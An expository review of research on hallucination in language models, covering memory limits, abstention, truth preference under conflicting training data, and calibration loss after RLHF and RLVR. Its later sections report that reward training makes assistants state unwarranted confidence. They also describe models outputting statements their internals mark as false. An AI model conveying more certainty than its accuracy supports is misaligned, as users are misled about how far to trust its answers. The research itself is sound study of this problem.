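A base model has to supply an answer instead of judging one. Wang, Xu and Guo analyse this case in *The Cost of Compression* (2026), using random facts that each have K possible answers. Storing an answer exactly takes log₂ K bits. If a model has less memory than that per fact and has to answer everything, it will get some questions wrong even though it saw the answers in training.

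With ten possible answers, each fact needs 3.32 bits. Suppose the model has only half of that, 1.66 bits per fact. It could keep a blurred record of all the answers, or exact answers to half the questions and nothing about the rest. The formulas of Wang and colleagues give these results for questions seen in training:

| What the memory holds | Reply when unsure | Right | Wrong | Average log loss |
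|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred record of everything | best guess | 74% | 26% | 1.66 bits |
| Exact answers to half | a guess | 55% | 45% | 1.66 bits |
| Exact answers to half | "I don't know" | 50% | 0% | 1.66 bits |

The log loss, computed from the model's probabilities over the ten answers before any decoder chooses a reply, is the same in every row. A model with a blurred record gives one answer 74% on every question and splits the rest among the other nine. A model with exact answers to half the questions gives the correct answer 100% on those and gives each answer 10% on the others. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's probabilities distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses.

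Limited memory therefore forces a model to lose information, but not to state falsehoods. In this example, the prediction loss is the same whether or not the model loses information in a way that allows useful abstention. Real facts differ in how often they appear, which should help with abstention, since the knapsack argument implies that a model does best by storing common facts well and dropping rare ones entirely.

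A model also needs memory to record which facts it has stored. Wang and colleagues point out that their main bound leaves out the memory needed to record which questions the model saw. Suppose a model stores the birth dates of a million people, and users might ask about any of 100 million names. An exact record of which million it has stored takes about 8 bits per person, half as much as the dates themselves. If the model is allowed to wrongly recognise one in ten of the other names, Guo and Li's formula reduces this to about 3.3 bits per person. But the model might then invent birth dates for nearly 10 million people.

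Guo and Li conclude that a model can't eliminate false acceptances unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory. This holds in the limit where the number of plausible falsehoods per fact grows to infinity. With a million falsehoods per fact, an exact list of all the facts takes about 21 bits per fact, and an exact list of half of them takes about 11, averaged over all the facts. With about 11 bits per fact, a model could accept the half it holds and reject everything else, with no false acceptances.

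Models with similar knowledge differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer correctly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on entities from a knowledge graph. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%. Most of this difference came from abstention, as Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. Developers can train models to abstain more, but some models already abstain too much. GPT-oss-20B, for example, declined 56% of the questions.

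In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025) built a rule for deciding when a model should abstain. They gave models questions together with passages of evidence, and by "compression failure" they meant that the prompt lacked information, regardless of what the model's parameters held. Their rule compares the information in the evidence with the amount needed to reach a target reliability. Raising an answer's probability from 10% to 95%, for instance, takes at least 2.9 bits. Guo and Li's theorem applies the same formula to storage. By that formula, a model needs 2.9 bits of memory per fact to accept 95% of facts and only 10% of non-facts.

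In a randomised experiment, Chlon and colleagues kept the number of passages at four and varied how many of them supported the answer. Increasing the supporting passages from none to three raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and lowered hallucination by 17.6 points. In a separate test on 528 questions, their rule brought hallucinations close to zero while abstaining on 24% of the questions. This supports the view that a system can refuse when it lacks information, provided it can estimate how much it has. The experiments did not test which facts a model discards in training, and the strength of a memory may be harder to estimate than the strength of a passage in the prompt.

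### Facts stored but not recalled

For the largest models, storage may no longer be the main problem, at least for facts that are not extremely obscure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyses 4 million responses from 13 models and separates facts that a model has not encoded from facts that it has encoded but fails to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested. Many of their errors were failures of recall, especially on rarer facts and on questions that reversed the direction in which a fact is usually stated. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled a substantial fraction of the facts they had otherwise missed.

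Lossy compression can't explain an error about a fact the model has kept, and a larger memory wouldn't necessarily correct it. But the 95–98% figure applies to the facts in that benchmark. If a birthday appears on only one web page, as Ilse Varga's does, storing it helps the model's predictions at most once per pass through the training data, so the knapsack argument gives little reason to expect even a very large model to keep it.

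## Whether prediction favours true statements when training texts disagree

The only page in the corpus that gives Ilse Varga's birthday misprints it, so nothing contradicts the error. On many other questions, the corpus contains both the correct answer and one or more wrong ones. A model might reproduce this mixture, or the pressure to compress might lead it to favour one answer.

The optimistic argument is that true statements are consistent with one another, while errors vary from text to text. Diaries, newspapers and astronomical tables agree on the date of a solar eclipse, so a model that stores the date, or a rule for calculating it, predicts them all better. Storing a mistyped date helps the model predict only the text that contains it. By the knapsack argument, a model with limited memory should keep the true date rather than the mistyped one.

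But some errors recur in nearly the same words across many texts, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Few people bother to write that it has no effect on your luck. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They distinguish imitative falsehoods from errors that come from learning the distribution badly, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 instead of 152,643. A better predictor would make fewer mistakes like that one, but it would be more likely to repeat the superstition about mirrors, as the largest GPT-3 model did.

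Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. To check whether models' errors came from imitating people or from the questions' odd wording, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The largest models did well on these versions, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Together, these results are good evidence that many of the errors were imitative. They don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because more than half of the questions were those left after the researchers removed ones that GPT-3 consistently got right.

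### What scattering does by itself

Suppose half of the texts about a problem give the right answer, and the other half are divided evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that matches the corpus gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. Greedy decoding then always produces the right answer, while sampling is wrong half the time. If all the mistaken texts agree on one wrong answer, that answer also gets 50%, and greedy decoding has no advantage.

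Both models match the frequencies in their training texts, and neither gives extra probability to a statement for being true. In the first case, the true statement is the most probable only because the other half of the probability is divided among ten different errors.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, considers whether compression adds a real preference. The starting point is an idealised sum of the bits needed to describe a corpus that mixes true and false answers:

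$$\text{total} = \text{true rule} + \text{false rule} + \text{which rule each text follows} + \text{answers, given the rule}$$

When each wrong answer is drawn at random from ten possible errors, no compact false rule can predict it, so encoding it takes an extra 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). One might expect a compressor to favour the correct answers, which take fewer bits to encode.

However, an ideal predictor would still give the errors a combined probability of 50%, because half the texts contain them. If it gave the truth 59%, its loss would rise by at least 0.02 bits per text. Giving the truth more probability than its share of the texts would therefore be a failure of distributional calibration, though a welcome one. Such a preference would have to come from the limits of actual models and training, so only experiments can show whether it exists.

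### Every problem solved once correctly and once wrongly

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, a step in the wrong solution contains an arbitrary error, so the answer might be 2x + 11. In the coherent corpus, the wrong solutions to problems of the same type all follow one false rule. If that rule turns a(b + c) into ab + c, the wrong answer is 2x + 5.

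The main score compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probability of the correct solution}}{\text{probability of the correct solution} + \text{total probability of all possible wrong ones}}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

Models with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution over random errors 59.0% of the time, and 59.4% of the time on a second corpus with a different design. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of all sizes favoured the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. The models therefore modestly favoured correct solutions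 over unpredictable errors, but not over consistent ones.

Smaller models scored much lower against random errors, with only 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters. A model that has not learned algebra spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, so these low scores don't mean that the models preferred falsehood. In a related test, even models of this size trained only on correct solutions scored 64% instead of nearly 100%. The preference for truth appeared only at 86 million parameters on the main corpus, and from 12 million on the second.

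The effect of frequency depended on whether the errors were random or followed a consistent false rule. When the corpus contained four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models still favoured correct solutions more than their frequency would predict, scoring 36.1% where a frequency-matching model would have scored 20%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models usually favoured the more common solution. With 60% of the solutions following the false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability on 72% of problems. With 80%, they did so on 90% of problems.

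Random errors also did less harm than a consistent false rule when the models had to write their own solutions. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Some of this gap would arise without any preference for truth, because greedy decoding favours the single most probable answer.

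### Three withdrawn claims

Krestnikov made a stronger case in the first version of the paper, in March 2026, reporting that models' accuracy at picking the correct answer rose from 65% to 85% as they grew, and that their preference depended on how compressible the errors were.

Those figures came from a pairwise test, which checks whether the correct solution is more probable than one particular wrong solution. When errors vary, a model can pass this test without preferring the truth. In the example with ten wrong answers, a frequency-matching model gives the truth 50% and the chosen error 5%, so it always passes. The 86-million-parameter models that scored 59.0% against all possible errors had a pairwise accuracy of 87.4%, or 77.6% when the correct solution was compared with the one error in the corpus. The pairwise measures overstated the excess over 50% by a factor of three to four.

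In the current version, from November 2026, Krestnikov withdraws three claims:

- that the preference for truth grows with the length of the description that the false system needs
- that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance
- that the effect appears at every model size

An experiment with several false rules shows the flaw in the claim about description length. For each problem, the corpus generator picked one of the false rules at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the correct solution's share of the probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%, even though pairwise accuracy rose from 79.1% to 90.1%. Accuracy rose because the extra rules spread probability over more varieties of wrong answer, leaving each with less, and not because the preference for truth had grown.

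Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured. The remaining results still support a weak form of the hopeful argument when a model cannot predict the errors, but they count against the idea that prediction will favour the truth over a consistent falsehood just because the falsehood is false.

### When the model can predict the error

If errors are at a disadvantage because they are unpredictable, making them predictable should remove that disadvantage. Krestnikov tested this by changing the rule for choosing each wrong answer in the corpus while scoring the models against the same set of possible errors.

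In one condition, a fixed list assigned an error to each possible last digit of one number in the problem. For example, if the relevant digit in 24 × 37 is 7 and the list gives +6 for 7, the wrong answer is always 894 instead of 888. A model can learn this list. Other versions based the error on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or on a calculation using all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. The results table gives the correct answer's share on new problems, using only cases where the right and wrong answers are equally long.

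| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| From one last digit (learnable) | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One consistent false rule, scored against its own answer only | 49.9% | 49.3% |

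The correct answer kept an advantage when the model couldn't predict the error, but fell to about 43% when it could. The pattern held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table selected, so a share of 43% doesn't mean that the models had adopted the false system. If we treat these averages as one typical problem, the correct answer had about 43% of the probability, the selected error 23%, and all the other possible errors 33%. A model that had mastered both multiplication and the table would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the selected error. Instead, about a third went to wrong answers that neither system produces, which suggests that the models were also unsure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov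 says that the saved results can't separate a shift towards the false system from lower confidence in the correct one. The corpora also contained different problems, so some models may have learned to multiply better than others.

Prediction may still favour the truth over a consistent false system if that system conflicts with everything around it. For example, a false rule for multiplying out brackets gives wrong results when someone checks the answer by substituting numbers. Krestnikov added steps to the coherent corpus to check results across different kinds of problem, and pairwise accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. This is the best evidence here that prediction favours true statements because they are consistent with one another, but Krestnikov did not repeat the experiment with the controlled score. Prediction also favoured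 the truth over one other false rule in an experiment with a different design, where accuracy was 55.6% in the largest models. We don't yet know which properties of a false rule determine whether this happens.

Misprinted dates resemble random errors, since two typists rarely make the same mistake. Myths and conspiracy theories are more like a consistent false rule because people copy them from one another. If these results carry over to ordinary text, prediction should filter out many misprints but few myths.

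### The value of recognising an unreliable text

The discussion so far has assumed that a text contains no clues to its reliability. Real texts contain many, and a model can reduce its loss by using them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of this reduction in a simple case.

Each text makes two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In a truthful text both answers are correct. In an unreliable text, chance picks each answer from a list of A possibilities, so it is occasionally correct. Let ρ be the share of truthful texts. A model that has memorised all the facts but ignores the type of text should give the correct second answer the probability a, and each wrong one b, where

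$$a = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{A}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\rho}{A}$$

Its average loss on that answer is

$$-a\log_2 a - (A-1)\,b\log_2 b$$

Once a model has identified the type of text, its loss is zero on truthful texts and log₂ A on unreliable ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ A.

If 80% of texts are truthful and the rest pick uniformly at random from ten possible answers, the true answer has probability a = 0.82 and each false answer has probability b = 0.02. Predicting the answer without using the type of text gives an expected loss of 0.23 + 1.02 = 1.25 bits. Using the type cuts the loss by nearly half, to 0.2 × 3.32 = 0.66 bits.

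The texts are not labelled by type, but the first statement is a strong clue. If it is false, the text is certainly unreliable. If it is true, the text is truthful with a probability of 0.8/0.82, or about 98%. A model that uses this clue perfectly has an average loss of 0.78 bits, which achieves most of the possible reduction. Log loss therefore rewards a model for working out whether a statement is true.

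The saving depends on false statements occurring together. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled "false". Falsehoods still seem likely to cluster, since a page that denies the moon landings probably contains other false claims.

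### Reliable means consistent with other texts

A model can judge a text's reliability only against the rest of its training data. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this by training models on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. After training, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version on 63.9% of test statements, and the well-spelled version a higher probability than the badly spelled one on 59.5%. Each comparison involved only two versions, so the scattering of claims across many versions cannot explain these preferences.

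To find out where such preferences come from, they added plainly worded biographies of some of the people, each agreeing with one style or the other, and tested the model on the remaining people. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the two styles had equal support and reversed when the novel style had nine times as much. So the model had learned which style tends to agree with other texts, which is useful evidence of truth when most texts are right but misleading when most are wrong.

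The same can happen with meaningless markers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, labelled statements with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string matched answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the second contradicted them. The first string was therefore "reliable" in the sense that its statements helped predict other training text. They then trained the model on new statements with these labels but without any answers. When questioned, the model relied more on the new statements that carried the reliable string. The effect was small, and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

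In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models prompts containing conflicting information. The models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source reversed this preference.

A model can recognise a text as dubious and still learn its contents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many invented documents as highly likely to be machine-written, but after training on them, it treated their false claims as true.

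### Representing truth without stating it

The toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues show how a model can track whether a statement is true. Given a subject and an answer, the model retrieves the answer it has memorised for that subject and compares the two. If they match, parts of the internal signal cancel. A later step rescales the signal to a standard size, which strengthens what is left and makes the next prediction more confident, whereas a mismatch leaves the prediction more spread out. A linear classifier can then detect from the model's internal activations whether the statement was true. "True" here means that the answer is the usual one for that subject in the training data, so a myth that most texts repeat would count as true.

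This ability took time to develop. In a corpus with 99% truthful texts, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. It then gave the correct second answer a probability of nearly 1 even in unreliable texts. The classifier began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model lowered the probability of the correct answer in unreliable texts.

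Learning to represent truth thus made the model less likely to state the truth after a falsehood. This lowers log loss, because the correct answer seldom comes next in unreliable texts. A model that detects that a page is from a conspiracy website predicts the rest of the page better by continuing with more conspiracy theories.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same behavior in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability when false sentences preceded a statement about which language someone speaks than when true sentences did. A linear classifier could still tell true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. The model had information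 about which statements were true, but the prediction objective did not generally reward using it to favour them.

A base model that continues a false text may output a statement that its internal state represents as false. It is debatable whether this is dishonest, since the model is continuing someone else's text rather than making its own claims. The difference between continuing a text and making a claim matters more once developers turn the model into an assistant.

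Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group the writers of their training texts into "personas". An encyclopedia and a public health agency, for example, write about different subjects but may share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that has learned this grouping can infer from a question whether a truthful or an untruthful writer is likely to answer it.

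One experiment used invented arithmetic in which each operation had a true and a false meaning. For instance, combining 3 and 2 might truly give 5, by addition, and falsely give 1, by subtraction. Some of the invented authors usually used the true meanings and others usually used the false ones. After training on their equations, a small transformer could extend an author's truthfulness to an operation it had never seen that author use. The model showed no clear pattern of this kind when each author was truthful about a different set of operations. Having true answers in the training data was not enough, because no group of authors gave them consistently across operations.

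Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations much more accurately than the answer to an unrelated operation, whichever type of author the model was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the author. If large models work the same way, later training may only have to change which answer they output. The experiment made true and false answers equally hard to compute, so it does not show whether prediction favours true answers when they are simpler to compute.

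Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, an early openly available assistant, on true answers to some of the *TruthfulQA* questions. On other questions about unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise. Part of the rise might come from a habit of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

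## Calibration before and after training on human feedback

Post-training usually goes beyond example answers like those used for Alpaca. It also rewards responses that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Neither reward is a log loss, so the reasons to expect a base model to be calibrated no longer apply once this training begins.

### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question with lettered answers, and the researchers compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated on several question sets, including *TruthfulQA*. Calibration usually improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got much worse when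 "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the models chose it too rarely.

When shown a few worked examples, the base models also gave fairly well calibrated probabilities that their own answers to open questions were true. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the largest model to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. After it was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion test (chance is 0.5 for both). A base model therefore has usable information about which questions it can't answer, at least on familiar kinds of question.

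Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they call a quick experiment on assistants that Anthropic had made from the same base models with RLHF. The assistants looked badly calibrated, though the paper shows only curves and gives no figure for calibration error. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the curves on three tests. On a question with two options, that temperature turns 95% and 5% into about 76% and 24%. Since one temperature worked for all three tests, RLHF had probably done little more than make the probabilities more extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

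OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. That is about ten times as high, but it still means an average gap of only about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

Calibration also varied widely between OpenAI models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. The answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

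### Asking the assistant how sure it is

Many commercial assistants don't provide their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to state their confidence instead. For comparison, they estimated each model's semantic confidence (the share of the most common answer) from ten samples per question. The table gives the ECE for this sampled confidence, then for a prompt that asked for four guesses with a probability for each. SciQ is a set of school-level science questions.

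| Assistant | TriviaQA | SciQ | *TruthfulQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 14 of the 15 comparisons. (The paper's definition of ECE mentions squared gaps, so these figures are best compared only with one another.) Much of the improvement came from asking for several guesses. When the prompt asked for only one, GPT-3.5's error on SciQ was 0.234, barely better than with sampling, and Claude 1's rose to 0.265. Asking the models to reason first did not help.

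Confidence scores with a better ECE were not always better at identifying right answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On TriviaQA, this score fell from 0.915 to 0.814 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.816 for Llama 2 when they used the four-guess confidence instead of sampling. It rose slightly for both GPT models. Llama 2's stated confidence was therefore closer to its average accuracy but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

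### How a reward sharpens probabilities

In RLHF, a reward model gives each response y a score r(y). Developers usually combine this reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the assistant keeps writing sensible text. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the assistant gives the response, π_base(y) is the base model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

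At the optimum, the expression in square brackets has the same value for every response. If one response had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the total. It follows that ln(π/π_base) equals r/β plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) sets out this derivation in full and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced direct preference optimization (DPO).

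Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, so that on questions like this the first answer is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by e⁴, or about 54.6, which raises them from 1.5 to about 82. The model now gives that answer a probability of 98.8%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 39 percentage points even though its knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

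Real training may stop before it reaches this optimum. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses an identity that, in the notation used here, says any model falls short of the best possible total by β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimum. Any change that raises the total therefore reduces the model's divergence from that optimum, the sharpened distribution.

Users may prefer the sharpened model. If one of the two answers is always correct, sampling from the original 60–40 split gives a correct answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). After sharpening, this rises to almost 60%. Greedy decoding would reach 60% with the base model, so the improvement comes from choosing the likelier answer more consistently.

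Sharpening also affects requests that have no correct answer. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o may give "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and Mistral-7B-Instruct picks the name "Avery" 40 times more often than its frequency in the American population would suggest. In both cases the model fails to match a distribution, and a more accurate model would not necessarily avoid this.

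### Rewards for sounding sure

The formula applies to whole responses, including any words about confidence. If a reward model scores "I'm certain" higher than "I'm not sure", RLHF makes the first phrase more common, regardless of the probability the language model assigns to the answer.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this preference. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score from 0 to 3 to another, and included an explanation of the scale in the model's input. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the dataset marked the response as inferior. Leng and colleagues note that the data for training reward models generally lacks explicit confidence scores, so these models have had little chance to learn when a high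 score is justified.

Assistants trained only on example conversations stated a wide range of confidence levels on multiple-choice questions about common sense. After RLHF or DPO, they mostly stated levels near the top of the scale. In Leng and colleagues' own training runs, RLHF generally improved accuracy but increased calibration error (ECE) and made stated confidence a less reliable way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

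*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. An openly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic statements (those with words expressing certainty) 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Training on these scores would mainly discourage hedging, but it would also discourage emphasis. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain answers 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89%, and hedged ones less than 10%, so a plain answer conveys nearly as much certainty to readers as an emphatic one.

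Even at the highest possible temperature, the language models still used confident words more often than hedges. Raising the temperature corrected the calibration of Anthropic's multiple-choice probabilities, but it may do little to correct overconfidence in the wording that users see.

Sharper probabilities, more confident wording and more accurate answers have different effects on measured calibration. Suppose a base model gives 100 answers a probability of 70% each, states that it is 70% sure of each, and gets 70 right. Post-training might change only one of these figures:

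| Change | Computed probability | Stated confidence | Right | ECE, computed | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper probabilities | 95% | 70% | 70% | 0.25 | 0 |
| More confident wording | 70% | 95% | 70% | 0 | 0.25 |
| More accurate answers | 70% | 70% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If all three changes happen together, both errors are 0.10. The gain in accuracy then hides more than half of the added overconfidence. A model's calibration can also worsen just because its answers improve and its confidence does not rise. This underconfidence is much less of a problem for users than overconfidence.

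### When the reward is for correct answers

RLVR removes the raters and any preference they have for confident wording, but it still sharpens probabilities. In the earlier example of a question with a 60% answer and a 40% answer, suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions and gives the likelier answer with probability q, its average reward is 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, whereas log loss would have kept q at 0.6. A penalty for diverging from the base model reduces the sharpening but doesn't eliminate it. The average rewards of the two answers differ by 0.2, so with β = 0.25 the optimal q is about 0.77.

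Ma and colleagues analyse the case with no penalty or anything else to keep the probabilities spread out. In that case, any optimum gives wrong responses no probability, and the model earns no reward for being uncertain. Their claim that any optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response is too strong, because when a question has several correct responses, dividing the probability among them earns the same reward. They suggest that the model's near-certainty that it is correct carries over to similar questions that it gets wrong.

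They measured the change while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a common RLVR method that compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. On the 2024 AIME, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variation between questions almost disappeared. Because better accuracy can reduce ECE on its own, they also calculated a version that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B was already an overconfident assistant before this training, so RLVR accounts for only a small part of its total error.

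Several studies compare the reward with log loss more directly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen3 assistant on identical data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss on example answers, produced well calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. This is better evidence about the objective's effect than comparing a developer's base model with its finished assistant. However, the "rejected" responses for DPO were blank on two of the datasets, so they didn't train the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared versions of Mistral, where only the DPO version was badly calibrated.

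*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. These models did not produce a range of confidence levels in their final decisions, so reinforcement learning had no cautious responses to reward.

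### Open models and their chat format

A published assistant usually differs from its base model in several ways. It has learned from example conversations, preferences and perhaps automatic checks, and researchers usually test it with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) isolated the effect of the template. They tested six openly available models on MMLU and used the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. The table shows the ECE.

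| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

After post-training, the average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and 0.220 with the chat template, even though accuracy rose from 68% to 72% and 73%, respectively. With the chat template, the smaller Gemma model got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have given almost every answer a probability close to 1. The larger model in each family had a lower ECE after post-training than the smaller one.

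Most of this increase appeared without the template, but a study of open-ended questions had different results. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base models and assistants 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. From the base model to the assistant, Llama 3.1 8B's count of these confident errors rose from 38 to 596, and its ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Across the five pairs, the number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35.

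Part of that growth occurred because the assistants gave high confidence to many more answers, both right and wrong. The share of these answers that were right is a better guide to how far to trust them. It was 96–97% for the base models and 74–90% for the assistants, so a confidence of 0.95 was about right for the base models but too high for the assistants.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' parameters, because some of it remained when they removed the chat template. Their counts suggest that the template mattered more than they conclude. For Llama 3 8B, the base model made 18 confident errors, while the assistant made 637 with the template and 108 without it. Removing the template therefore left only about 15% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B.

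Their measure of confidence, a geometric mean of token probabilities, may explain some of the template's effect. A one-token answer with a probability of 50% has an average of 50%, but if the same token appears in a sentence with 13 almost certain tokens, the average is above 95%. Assistants that answer in full sentences would therefore look more confident even if the probability they gave the fact itself were the same. The assistants were also about 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models here, which by itself adds to overconfidence. Both problems are smaller on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but few people use a chatbot that way.

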